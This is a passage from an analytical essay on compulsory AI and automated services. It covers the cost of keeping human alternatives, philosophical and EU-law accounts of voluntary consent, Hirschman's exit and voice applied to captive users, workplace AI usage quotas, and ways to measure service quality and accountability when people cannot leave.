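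A human or offline alternative helps only the people the law covers. Both US memos exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula would have fallen outside them. The British draft guidance makes a similar exception for systems that only apply rules set by a person, according to Inside Privacy. The guidance gives the example of a till that accepts some types of payment card and refuses others, but a court might well treat a welfare debt differently. The French ruling avoids this problem because it applies to any compulsory online service, however simple the software.

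### The case against these rights

The cost per person of keeping a second route open rises as fewer people use it. If a paper route costs $1 million a year to run, each application costs $5 when 200,000 people use it and $100 when 10,000 do. At some point, the government could do more for the remaining users by spending the money on sending someone to help them at home. A rule like the French one limits the expense by reserving the alternative for people who cannot use the main service even with support. Organisations can also share the cost, as British banks do in their hubs.

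A right to speak to a person can also slow service for those who need it most. Suppose an office has ten employees who each handle six calls an hour, and 55 people an hour call with problems that software cannot solve. The employees can answer all of them. If another 15 callers an hour ask for a person to answer simple questions, the queue grows by ten people every hour. After three hours, a new caller waits about half an hour, even with an urgent problem such as a stopped pension. The office would need two more employees to keep up.

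This is a good reason to let software try the simple questions first, which CalChamber wanted to protect and AB 1609 allows. It is a weaker reason to refuse callers who ask for a person, because the office cannot know in advance which callers have simple questions, and the widow may also begin by asking when payments are due.

The more fundamental objection is that these rights could preserve inferior methods. Stanford RegLab (2023), a comment by researchers and former officials on the draft of the 2024 memo, warned that broad requirements would "deter and ossify innovation" in benefit systems that badly need it. As an extreme example, it pointed out that the US Postal Service could not let people opt out of the digit recognition it uses to process mail, a technology that dates from 1965. It also noted that 44% of human decisions about eligibility for food assistance contain errors. Not every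 such error changes who gets help, but the human alternative is not necessarily safer.

The final memo dealt with the postal example by covering only AI that is a principal basis for a significant decision or action, but the general point still holds. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading caught a larger share of cancers than two radiologists did. If every woman had a right to screening without AI, clinics would have to reserve scarce radiologists for a method that probably misses more tumours. Some women might still want that method, but a public health service could reasonably refuse to offer it.

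Lawmakers could let an operator withdraw the non-AI method once an independent trial has shown that the AI replacement works at least as well, including for the people most likely to have trouble with it. The operator would still need someone who can correct mistakes. For example, a woman who finds a lump three months after a clear screening result needs a doctor to examine her, whether a person or an AI read her scan.

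## Whether people without an alternative can consent

The woman who stays on the line with her pension office's AI agent has not thereby agreed to deal with it, although organisations that close an older route often treat use of the new one as agreement. Consent normally counts only if people give it voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. Philosophers disagree about whether a choice can be voluntary when every alternative is terrible. EU data protection law has its own test for valid consent, and a public body might not need consent at all.

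### Two accounts of voluntary choice

The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each person is. The most desirable woman and man marry, then the next two, until the last pair can only marry each other or stay single. Both might have preferred someone else, but Nozick thought they still marry voluntarily, because everyone before them had a right to choose as they did.

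The political philosopher Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, criticised this account and began to develop another. In her view, people act involuntarily if they do something because they have no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone wronged them. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of her examples. Daisy wants to leave her city, but it lies in a desert and she would die on the way. Nobody stops her, so she is free to leave, but she stays involuntarily. Wendy's city is surrounded by a fence she could never get past. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there.

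Hirose, in *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, a review of Olsaretti's 2004 book, sets out the libertarian reasoning about a worker and an employer. Applied to a bank that closes the last branch in a town, it goes like this:

1. If the bank acts within its rights, it does not infringe its customer's rights.
2. If it does not infringe her rights, it does not make her unfree.
3. If it does not make her unfree, she uses its app voluntarily.

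Olsaretti rejects the third step, since Daisy is free in this sense too but stays only because she would otherwise die. Hirose argues that, as a consequence, libertarians who defend markets because people choose voluntarily in them have a reason to make sure that everyone has acceptable options, perhaps through a guaranteed minimum.

The libertarian writer de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that in Olsaretti's scheme people are forced without anyone forcing them. This is a fair point about blame, since nobody made the desert in Olsaretti's example, but it matters less for consent. If a customer agrees only because she could not manage without a bank account, her agreement is weak evidence of what she wants, whoever is at fault.

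The two accounts lead to different verdicts in some of the cases that matter here.

| Case | Olsaretti | Nozick |
|---|---|---|
| The last branch closes lawfully, and a customer uses the app only because she cannot manage without it | Involuntary | Voluntary |
| Her neighbour loses the same branch but prefers the app | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| A claimant must use an automated system to get money for food, and the agency has a right to require this | Involuntary | Voluntary |
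| An agency unlawfully demands money, and a claimant pays because she would otherwise lose her benefit | Involuntary | Involuntary |

On Nozick's account, whether the claimant who needs money for food chooses voluntarily depends on where the agency's rights come from. If the law gives her a benefit without conditions, an official who requires a face scan exceeds his rights, and her submission to it may be involuntary. But Nozick's own theory is about moral rights that exist before any law, and it gives nobody a right to welfare. Under that theory, an agency could attach almost any condition to a benefit without making her choice involuntary. This is hard to accept as an account of consent, because a hungry person would submit to the scan whatever she thought of it.

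### Which alternatives are acceptable

Olsaretti needs an objective standard for which alternatives are acceptable, because otherwise people could make their choices involuntary just by being fussy. In an example from Colburn, a party guest who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. Olsaretti suggests well-being as the standard. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (Widerquist 2008) uses theories of human need to work out what a person requires to have a reasonable alternative.

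Colburn counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would harm people so seriously that nobody could reasonably expect them to bear it. The harm can also fall on someone whose well-being they treat as their own, such as a child who would go without rations. Colburn judges each alternative on its own merits, so a 20-minute walk to a branch doesn't become unacceptable just because the app takes one minute.

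By this standard, many customers who complain about the app use it voluntarily. A healthy man with a car can drive nine miles to the next branch once a month. His neighbour, who cannot drive and gets confused by the app's security checks, may lose her savings or miss her rent. There is no exact distance at which a branch stops being an acceptable alternative, but before closing one, a bank could ask its regular visitors how they would manage without it.

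It is harder to say whether moral reasons can make a choice involuntary. Suppose a paid carer must use an automated system to order a client's medicine. She would lose nothing by refusing, but the client would suffer. Colburn counts only harm to the person choosing and those close to them, partly because otherwise anyone who did what morality required would be acting involuntarily. Olsaretti replies in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that the moral character of the options should count too. Olsaretti's view seems to fit this case better, since the carer can hardly be said to have agreed to the system when refusing would mean abandoning her client.

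Whether people act voluntarily also depends on what they believe their options are. In another of Colburn's examples, a robber points a gun at a bank manager called Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. The gun was empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acted involuntarily. The same reasoning applies to someone who calls the US Social Security Administration and doesn't know that saying "agent" leads to a person. She may have an acceptable alternative, but she stays with the program because she thinks she has none. An organisation that hides its helpline therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that the helpline was open.

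### People who would have chosen the system anyway

The neighbour who prefers the app resembles Wendy. The neighbour had no say in closing the branch, but would have banked by app even if the branch had stayed open. An advantage of Olsaretti's account is that it does not imply that every contented customer is a victim.

The customer's voluntary use of the app is still not consent to the closure. Similarly, Wendy likes her city, but that does not mean she gave anyone permission to build the fence. The customer may also stop being content with the app. If it starts rejecting her payments, she will want a branch and be in Daisy's position, even if the bank has changed nothing else. To find out whether she accepts that risk, the bank would have to ask her separately, for example whether she would object to losing the counter as a backup.

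### Freely given consent in EU law

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Under the regulation's introductory notes, consent is not free if people cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and it is unlikely to be free where power is clearly unequal, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. When judging whether consent is free, courts must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to data use that the contract does not need.

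A Munich appeal court applied these rules in April 2026 to an online club that sells discounted branded goods. New members had to click one button that confirmed both their account and their consent to a newsletter. The club argued that it could keep prices low only if the newsletter helped it sell stock quickly. The court saw no objective reason why the club could not deliver the goods without sending the newsletter, and it held that the consent was not free (OLG München, *Verstoß gegen Koppelungsverbot bei erzwungener Einwilligung in Erhalt von Newslettern bei Online-Shop*, 2026). Members could unsubscribe later, but refusing should have been as quick and easy as accepting.

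The law thus sets a much lower threshold than Colburn's serious harm. Nobody needs cheap branded clothes, and people join such a club voluntarily. They may still not have freely consented to the newsletter, because the club gave them no way to join without accepting it.

The Munich court noted that not all pressure makes consent unfree. It also considered whether people can get an equivalent offer elsewhere, though legal commentators disagree about whether this is relevant. Some courts are more lenient about consent tied to a contract. AG Nürnberg's *Wirksamkeit datenschutzrechtlicher Einwilligungen bei Kopplung an Vertragsbedingungen* (2025) records a local court's view that such consent can be voluntary if people are not under undue pressure.

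The GDPR test applies only when an organisation relies on consent, one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Others include performing a contract, complying with a legal duty and carrying out a public task. A bank can often let an AI agent process a customer's request without asking for her consent, because the bank needs the data to do what she asked.

### Deutsche Bahn's discount tickets

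From October 2023, Germany's main railway company sold its discounted "saver" tickets only to customers who gave an email address or mobile number, according to heise online's *Backtracking on digital plans*. This applied even at a ticket counter, where a clerk could have printed the ticket. Standard tickets required neither. If a saver ticket cost €30 and a standard one €80, a passenger with neither would have paid €50 more for the same journey. The requirement involved ordinary customer records and no AI.

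Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued. On July 10, 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt ruled that Deutsche Bahn had no legal ground for collecting the data. ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker July 2025* (2025) summarises how the court dealt with three possible grounds:

- **Consent.** Customers had not agreed voluntarily, particularly because of Deutsche Bahn's dominant position. They had no real choice about giving their details.
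- **Contract.** The company did not need the details to carry out the contract, since it could hand over the ticket at the counter.
- **Legitimate interests.** This ground, which lets companies use data for reasonable purposes of their own, failed for the same reason.

Railway companies think the court read the contract too narrowly. CIT, an international railway association, reports that its data protection experts discussed the case with a senior Deutsche Bahn lawyer. The criticism was that a railway must also tell passengers about things like delays, and that companies should be free to offer some products only on certain conditions. Messages about delays are useful, but the company could have sent them to passengers who wanted them, and a passenger with no phone or email gains nothing from having to supply an address.

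The objection about business freedom is stronger, since nobody has a right to a discount. Nozick would presumably say that anyone who gave an address did so voluntarily. Colburn's test would often give the same answer, because many passengers could afford the standard fare. The court's stricter approach makes sense for a dominant company, which could otherwise collect almost any information by charging more to people who refuse to give it. A small coach company with many rivals would have less power to do this.

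The ruling came after the practical dispute was largely over, because the company had already announced that it would sell saver tickets without contact details from mid-December 2024. BAGSO, a federation of older people's organisations, welcomed the change in *Deutsche Bahn lenkt bei Sparpreisen ein* (2024) but pointed out that many rural and smaller stations no longer have counters. A right to buy a ticket without an email address is of little use at those stations, because there is nobody to buy it from. Data protection law does not require a company to keep its counters open, though it can stop the company from demanding information there.

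### Meta and equivalent alternatives

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Facebook had abused its dominance. To use the social network, people had to accept terms that let the company combine their Facebook data with data about what they did on other websites and apps. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which decided *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* on July 4, 2023.

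The CJEU held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent. But dominance can limit users' freedom to choose and create a clear imbalance between them and the company, so it is an important factor in whether consent is free, which the company has to prove (SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find*). Users must also be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the contract does not require, without giving up the whole service. According to IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*, the company should offer users who refuse an equivalent alternative, which can be a paid version.

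The difficult part is deciding how high the fee can be. A free service that loses advertising income when people refuse consent can reasonably charge something, but a high enough fee would leave poorer users with no choice. The court allowed only an "appropriate" fee and did not say how much that is. Deutsche Bahn's higher standard fare would be hard to justify as such a fee, because saver tickets are cheaper mainly because they tie passengers to a particular train, and a passenger without email can accept that restriction as well as anyone else.

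Suppose a dominant bank asks callers to let it keep recordings of their voices to train its AI agent. The bank does not need the recordings to change a standing order, so under the Meta ruling it should let callers refuse and still get the same service by phone. It would not have to offer them a human clerk, because the AI agent could change the standing order without keeping the recording.

### Public authority without individual consent

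A defender of automated public services can accept all this and reply that consent is the wrong test for these services. Governments don't ask taxpayers to agree to income tax, or benefit claimants to agree to the rules on earnings. If one person's refusal could block these rules, there would be no tax system to pay for pensions. A public body can have the lawful authority and good reasons it needs without each person's agreement.

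This reply is largely right, and it is much older than automation. John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. David Hume answered in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on daily wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He compared Locke's argument to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume still thought people had a duty to obey their government, because society could not survive otherwise.

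The pension office therefore does not need the woman's permission to introduce an AI agent, just as it didn't need her permission to use paper forms, and her dislike of the agent doesn't make it illegitimate. But if the office relies on its authority, it has to show that the law allows the change and that its reasons are good enough. It should be able to explain why it closed the staffed line, what evidence it had about the agent's errors and how she can get a mistake corrected. Parliament can vote to give the office the legal power, but most voters may have smartphones and no trouble with the agent, so a majority's approval is little evidence of how the closure affects everyone else.

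The office also cannot cite people's use of the agent as agreement if it required that use on the grounds that their consent was unnecessary. It can truthfully report that two million people called the agent, but it cannot describe those calls as acceptance.

A system that lacks legal authority does not gain it because people use it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, some people confirmed their yearly earnings and then paid what the department demanded, but this did not make the debts lawful.

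Under India's Aadhaar law, the government can make an identity check compulsory, but whoever runs the check must generally also obtain the person's consent. A mother who needs the ration can hardly refuse. Asking for her consent may be a useful way to tell her what will happen to her data, but her agreement adds nothing to the government's authority. A notice explaining the legal requirement and what to do if the check fails would be more honest.

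Banks cannot rely on this reply in the same way, because no electorate gave them authority over their customers. They do have property rights, and they don't need each customer's consent to close a branch. But when a service is as necessary as a bank account and people have no alternative, the government has a good reason to make banks justify closing branches.

### Digital resignation

People also accept practices they dislike because they think resistance is futile. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow called this digital resignation in a 2019 article, *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They described people who want to control what companies know about them but feel they can't. They argued that companies encourage this feeling, for example with privacy policies that are hard to understand.

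*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. In it, 84% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers classified the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned.

That share is less striking than it sounds, because about 55% of people would have agreed with both statements even if their two answers were unrelated (0.84 × 0.65). Given the separate totals, the share could only have been between 49% and 65%. The survey is good evidence that many people hold both views, but weaker evidence that holding both is a distinct state of mind. Some people also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, which would raise all three figures.

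*What Can I Really Do?* (2016), by Eszter Hargittai and Alice Marwick, drew on focus groups with 40 young adults. Participants understood many of the risks to their privacy and took some precautions, but often felt that they could not prevent violations. Researchers can use focus groups to learn how people explain their behaviour, but they cannot tell from 40 volunteers how common the attitude is, and participants may repeat what others in the room have just said.

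All this research concerns data collected online, mostly by companies, and predates today's AI agents, but it gives a reason not to treat silence as consent. A resigned caller might never ask for a clerk, even if one is available. If she is wrong to think asking is futile, she is in Hilda's position, and the office could help by telling her about the clerk. Better information will not help her if asking really is futile. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to ask callers what alternatives they think they have and then test whether those alternatives work.

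### Consent in the earlier cases

Of the cases below, the Utah acne pilot comes closest to ordinary consent, because patients sign up for a treatment they could get elsewhere. The screening row describes a hypothetical clinic that uses the Swedish method as routine care, because taking part in a trial raises separate questions.

| Case | Was consent claimed? | Was it needed? | Was it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
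| Breast screening with AI | For the examination | For the examination, but probably not for how staff read the scan | Women could decline screening but not choose who reads the scan |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | Yes, by signing up | Yes | Yes, for patients who can see a doctor instead |
| US Social Security's AI voice program | Not explicitly | No, but the agency needs lawful authority | Only for callers who know how to reach a person and can wait |
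| British branch closures | Banks cite digital use as customers' preference | Not for the closure itself | Doubtful once the last usable branch has gone |
| Robodebt | The department treated confirmed yearly totals as a basis for debts | No, but it needed lawful authority and had none | No, because people did not know how it would use the totals |
| Indian ration checks | Yes, as a formal step | Required by the Aadhaar law, although the check is compulsory | Not for families who need the food |

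## What usage and complaints show when people cannot leave

If people can reach a pension office only through its AI agent, the office cannot treat their calls as consent, and it can learn little from the number of calls about how well the agent works. An organisation can normally detect falling quality from falling use, because dissatisfied people stop coming. When people have nowhere else to go, it has to listen to their complaints or look for its own mistakes.

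### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how firms and other organisations find out that they are getting worse. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, appeal or protest, which he called voice. Leaving is usually easy, and managers soon notice the lost revenue, but they may not know why customers left. Complaining takes more effort but can tell managers what went wrong.

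Hirschman thought a firm recovers best when some customers are alert and others are slow to react. The alert ones leave early enough to warn it, and the others keep it in business while it fixes the problem. Loyal customers put off leaving, so they are more likely to try complaining first. He also pointed out that complaints carry more weight when the customer could still leave.

### A model with 1,000 users

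Suppose 1,000 people need to change their bank details with a pension office. Using the AI agent is worth *q* points minus each person's difficulty score. The score is close to 0 for people who find such agents easy and close to 100 for someone who is hard of hearing and anxious about making a mistake, with everyone else spread evenly in between. Speaking to a clerk is worth 30 points to everyone, allowing for the wait. Leaving the details unchanged is worth −40, because the next payment will go to a closed account. People choose the option worth most to them, and use the agent if there is a tie.

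When *q* is 80, a person with personal cost *c* prefers the agent to a clerk if 80 − *c* is at least 30, so everyone with a cost of up to 50 uses it. If a bad update lowers *q* to 60, the highest cost at which people use the agent falls to 30, and another 200 people go to the clerks. Without clerks, the only alternative is going without, which is worth −40. Since 60 − *c* is at least −40 for everyone, nobody stops using the agent after the update.

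| | *q* = 80 | *q* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| With clerks: people using the agent | 500 | 300 |
| With clerks: average value per person | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Without clerks: people using the agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Without clerks: average value per person | 30 | 10 |

People lose 8 points on average from the bad update if there are clerks and 20 if there are none, but usage falls only when there are clerks. Usage is just as misleading when the clerks are removed. At a quality of 80, removing them doubles use of the agent while the average value falls from 42.5 to 30, so a manager who looked only at usage would think the change had been a success.

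Usage does eventually fall. If *q* drops below 60, people with the highest costs start to go without, and at 50 the agent has lost 100 users. How soon this happens depends on how badly people need the service. If going without were worth −10, as it might be for booking cinema tickets, the same bad update would cut usage from 900 to 700 even without clerks.

The model assumes that the agent works equally well for everyone, that there are always enough clerks and that people know how good the agent is. The last assumption is often false. The women in the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, could not tell how accurately anyone had read their scans. Even when people can judge quality, usage can fall without the agent getting worse. If shorter queues raised the value of speaking to a clerk from 30 to 50, use of the agent would drop from 500 to 300.

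### The Nigerian railways

Hirschman did not think that exit always helps. In the 1960s, Nigeria's state railway performed badly even when carrying peanuts hundreds of miles from the north to the ports, a trip on which trains should easily have beaten trucks. Hirschman thought competition from trucks made the railway less likely to improve, because it drew away the shippers who minded delays most and who would otherwise have pressed hardest for better trains. The railway's managers could put up with losing these customers because the government covered its deficits.

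Hirschman made a similar argument about schools. Milton Friedman wanted parents to be able to move their children to another school without using what he called "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman replied that the parents who care most about quality may leave first, leaving the public school without the people most likely to improve it. If they had to stay, they might fight for changes that helped every child.

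The railway is a single case, and Hirschman could not observe how it would have performed without trucks. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) tested a related idea with tweets to major American airlines. Customers tweeted more at an airline when its flights ran late, especially in markets where it operated a large share of the flights. Having fewer alternatives seems to make people complain more. But in the paper's model, complaints work because the airline wants to keep the customer's future business. A pension office loses no income when a caller is unhappy, so it has less reason to respond.

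### When captive users can complain

Removing the alternative strengthens complaints if influential people can no longer leave the system and someone has to answer to them. If everyone must use the same AI agent, its users include journalists and the parents of government ministers, and the office that runs it may fix an error for everybody after one of them complains. Complaints can also work quickly when a change affects many people at once. For example, Britain's tax authority dropped its plan for yearly helpline closures the day after announcing it.

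Many captive users, however, have no time to complain, no money for a lawyer or too little standing for anyone to listen. A nurse cannot spend her shift on hold to report a wrong answer, and a claimant may not want to annoy the agency that pays her rent. Influential people often still have alternatives. A man whose accountant deals with the tax authority has little reason to campaign for a better helpline. Even widely reported complaints can have no effect, as when Australian ministers kept defending Robodebt after newspapers had reported false debts.

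AI services may also trap different people from the ones Hirschman had in mind. The Nigerian railway lost customers who were good at complaining. When a pension office removes its clerks, it traps the people who find the AI agent hardest to use, and they may find complaining hard too.

To add complaints to the model, suppose a person is badly served if the agent is worth less than zero to them. Without clerks, this is true of 200 people when *q* is 80 and 400 when *q* is 60. If one in ten of them complains, complaints double from 20 to 40, which gives the office a warning it could not get from usage. But suppose people can complain only through the agent, and anyone with a personal cost above 80 finds this too difficult. The office then gets no complaints when *q* is 80, although 200 people are badly served, and 20 when *q* is 60.

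### AI quotas at work

Some employers now require their staff to use AI and track how much they use it. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, told employees that embracing AI was "a baseline expectation", according to Osmonbekov's *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026). The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Other workplaces require staff to use a certain number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

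Employers have a reasonable case for putting some pressure on staff to use AI. People may ignore a useful tool because it takes time to learn, or because they fear losing their jobs if they show what it can do. A usage target gets them past the first attempt. Usage is also often easier to measure than the quality of someone's work.

But employees can meet a usage target without getting anything useful from the AI. A Microsoft engineer quoted by Gergely in *The Pulse* worried about appearing to use too little AI, so the engineer asked it questions that the documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long as looking them up, and had it build prototypes that were immediately discarded. At Salesforce, a widget showed employees the minimum they were expected to spend on AI, recently $170 a month. Some met it by asking for software unrelated to their work. At Amazon, employees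 reportedly set AI agents to work on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard. These accounts show that staff inflated their usage, but they don't show how often this happened.

### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office, sales and research employees an AI assistant in March 2025. A salesperson, for example, could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. But by the end of the month, only 14.8% of employees had tried it.

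The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of about 2% of an average month's pay after that. By the end of June, 59% had used the assistant at least once, so the rule got many people to try it. The rest had never submitted a query, despite the fines.

The researchers could read every query, and they counted 31% as low quality. A query was low quality if it exactly repeated an earlier one by the same employee that month, or if a language model classified it as personal or unrelated to work. Employees also rushed to submit queries as the deadline approached. Each of the last workdays accounted for 7–8% of the month's total, compared with about 3% a day earlier in the month.

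The true share of useless queries could be higher or lower. An employee who asked a different pointless question about a product each time would have gone undetected, while someone who repeated a question may have wanted a better answer. But repetition was concentrated near the deadline, which suggests that most of it was done to meet the quota.

In July the company began lowering the target to 100. Local branches told their staff at different times, and some kept the old target until the end of the year, so the researchers could compare the two targets.

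| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who went more than 10% over it | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Gong and colleagues compared branches over time and estimate that the lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30%. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by about 3, a change small enough to be chance. Employees had mostly stopped wasting time on AI, though the drop in total usage could be mistaken for a loss of interest in it.

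Monthly sales among more than 500 sales employees rose by about 7% after the change. The employees may have had more time to sell, or may have used the assistant better. The sales estimate is less certain than the one for queries because the employees came from only eight branches.

Use above the quota is probably more informative than total use, because nobody required it. Five times as many active users went well past the target after it was lowered to 100, but this is partly because the lower target was easier to pass, and some users may still have been aiming for 200 out of habit.

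The company changed the rule because branches passed on complaints that the quota took too much time. Headquarters had not examined what people were asking or even how much they used the assistant. The effect of the complaints is consistent with Hirschman's argument. But these employees had local managers to speak for them, and the company was paying for the hours they wasted, whereas the time a pension caller spends with an AI agent costs the office almost nothing.

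### Why employers changed course

Cost also led many technology companies to reconsider. Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which Gergely estimates would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, though Meta probably pays much less. Meta took down its leaderboard soon after the figures became public. By June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). In *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026), a consultant described companies with 20,000 developers who might each spend $200 a month on tokens, or $4 million a month in total.

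Amazon scrapped its leaderboard in May 2026 and issued new guidance to its engineers in October. It now calls token counts "deeply flawed" as a measure of productivity, but keeps them because they still correlate with useful output. It tells managers to find out why some people use AI very little and whether the heaviest users are getting more done. When engineers find that AI does not help, Amazon calls this "a finding, not a failing" and asks them to document the reasons and tell their manager, Osmonbekov reports.

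This is a sensible way to use the figures, because a manager who asks why someone isn't using AI may learn that AI does their work badly. But it depends on employees feeling safe enough to answer honestly. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them, so a company that replaced its token counts with a staff survey might get inflated answers too. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher quoted by the Washington Post, found that requiring employees to use AI may raise productivity at first, but that they later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to do just enough to meet the requirement.

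### Compulsory software in a bank

Researchers studying business software ran into this problem long before AI quotas. In the standard model of technology acceptance, people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Most tests of the model involved people who were free to refuse the system. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) tested it in *Do I really have to?*, a field study of banking employees who had to use a particular system to do their jobs. They found that the model's factors were related differently than when use is voluntary.

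One likely reason is that an employee who needs the system to keep her job will intend to use it whatever she thinks of it. Use and acceptance should therefore be measured separately. A later study at a multi-bank holding company, *Organisational influences on attitudes in mandatory system use environments*, followed employees' attitudes to a compulsory system over time and examined how management could influence those attitudes.

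Removing the alternatives makes people rely on AI, but a usage quota may not. Bank employees who can do their work only through the software rely on it, even if they dislike it. An employee with a monthly quota of AI queries can meet it by asking the assistant for jokes and still write the sales report by hand. The pension caller is more like the bank employees, because her payment depends on the agent getting her details right. But the bank can ask the same employees every month what is going wrong, whereas the pension office may never hear again from a caller who gave up.

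### What to measure instead

Operators can still find out how good a service is when people cannot leave it. Each way of measuring quality has its own biases, and some can make a service look better as it gets worse.

| Evidence | The AI service looks too good if | It looks too bad if |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys that include people who gave up | They do not reply, or have learned to expect little | Angry people are keener to reply |
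| Human checks of randomly chosen cases | Reviewers see the AI's answer first, or the file lacks the fact that would reveal the error | Reviewers count reasonable differences of judgement as errors |
| A comparison group with a human service | The human service is understaffed | The human service gets extra staff for the trial |
| Repeat contacts | People give up after one attempt | People call back about something new |
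| Reversals on appeal | People with good cases do not appeal | Appellants provide evidence that the system never had |

A low appeal rate may mean that decisions are accurate or that people are too exhausted to challenge them. The share of appeals that succeed does not show which is true, even if the appeal body always reaches the right answer.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 1,000 |
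| Appeals against wrong decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 50 | 50 |
| Appeal rate | 1% | 1% |
| Appeals that succeed | 50% | 50% |

Agency B makes ten times as many mistakes as Agency A, but their appeal figures are identical because only one in 20 of the people Agency B wrongs appeals, compared with one in two at Agency A. Successful appeals still show what kinds of mistakes an agency makes. If several people win for the same reason, the agency should look for everyone else with the same problem.

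Operators can easily count repeat contacts, but the count is misleading when callers lose hope of getting help. Suppose an agent fails 200 of every 1,000 callers, and 80% of those call again within a month, making 160 repeat calls. After a bad update it fails 300, but only 30% of them call again because callers have learned that it rarely helps. Repeat calls drop to 90, even though the agent is failing more people. Operators should also check whether the problem was eventually solved, for example whether the caller's next pension payment arrived.

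A survey misses people who gave up unless the operator looks for them. The US Social Security Administration, for example, surveyed only callers who had spoken to an employee. Suppose 600 of 1,000 callers finish their call and 90% of them are satisfied, while 400 give up and 10% of those are satisfied, perhaps because they found help elsewhere. Surveying only those who finished would give a satisfaction rate of 90%, but the rate for all callers is 58%.

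Including callers who gave up in the survey helps less if they are less likely to reply. If 40% of callers who finished reply, but only 20% of those who gave up do, the result is 70%. The office knows how many people gave up, so it can give their answers more weight. That would bring the estimate back to 58% if the people who replied were typical. Telephone surveys might also miss the people who find telephones hardest to use, so the office should try letters or visits for some of them.

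Having people check random cases is the best way to tell the two agencies apart, because it does not depend on users doing anything. In a sample of 200 decisions from each agency, reviewers would expect to find about two errors at Agency A and 20 at Agency B. They should decide each case before seeing the AI's answer, which might influence them. Gong and colleagues checked their classification software in a similar way. Three people sorted 1,000 random queries, and the software's agreement with the majority scored 0.815, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

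A reviewer who sees only the file can repeat the system's mistake. Someone checking a Robodebt case against the yearly income total would have found the arithmetic correct and might well have approved a false debt. Reviewers therefore need to contact some of the people affected and ask for documents such as payslips. There may also be no file for someone who hung up before the agent understood her, so random checks cannot replace surveys.

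**Comparison groups.** Keeping a human service for some people lets an operator see what would have happened without the AI. The Australian bank that wrongly cut jobs after introducing a voice bot had no such comparison. The Chinese company created one by accident, because its branches changed the target at different times. The timing was not random, but Gong and colleagues found that neither the branches' characteristics nor their earlier AI use predicted it, and that the branches had followed similar trends beforehand.

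A pension office could do better by letting a random tenth of its callers speak to a clerk. The clerks would need enough time to provide a normal service, because almost any AI agent would look good compared with a two-hour wait. The office could then compare how often each group's payments went astray.

If those callers could choose between the clerk and the agent, the office would also regain a usage figure that reflects the agent's quality. In the model, 50 of 100 such callers would choose the agent when its quality was 80, and 30 would when it fell to 60. The other 900 would all use it at either quality level.

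## Who answers for errors when there is no alternative

When a pension office finds that its AI agent makes mistakes, someone still has to explain them to the people affected and correct them. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

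By this definition, an office that only publishes its agent's error rate is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body can question it about the errors. The consequences need not be formal penalties. Many ombudsmen cannot impose them, but Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums because they can still be very effective at getting people compensated.

### From a clerk to an AI agent

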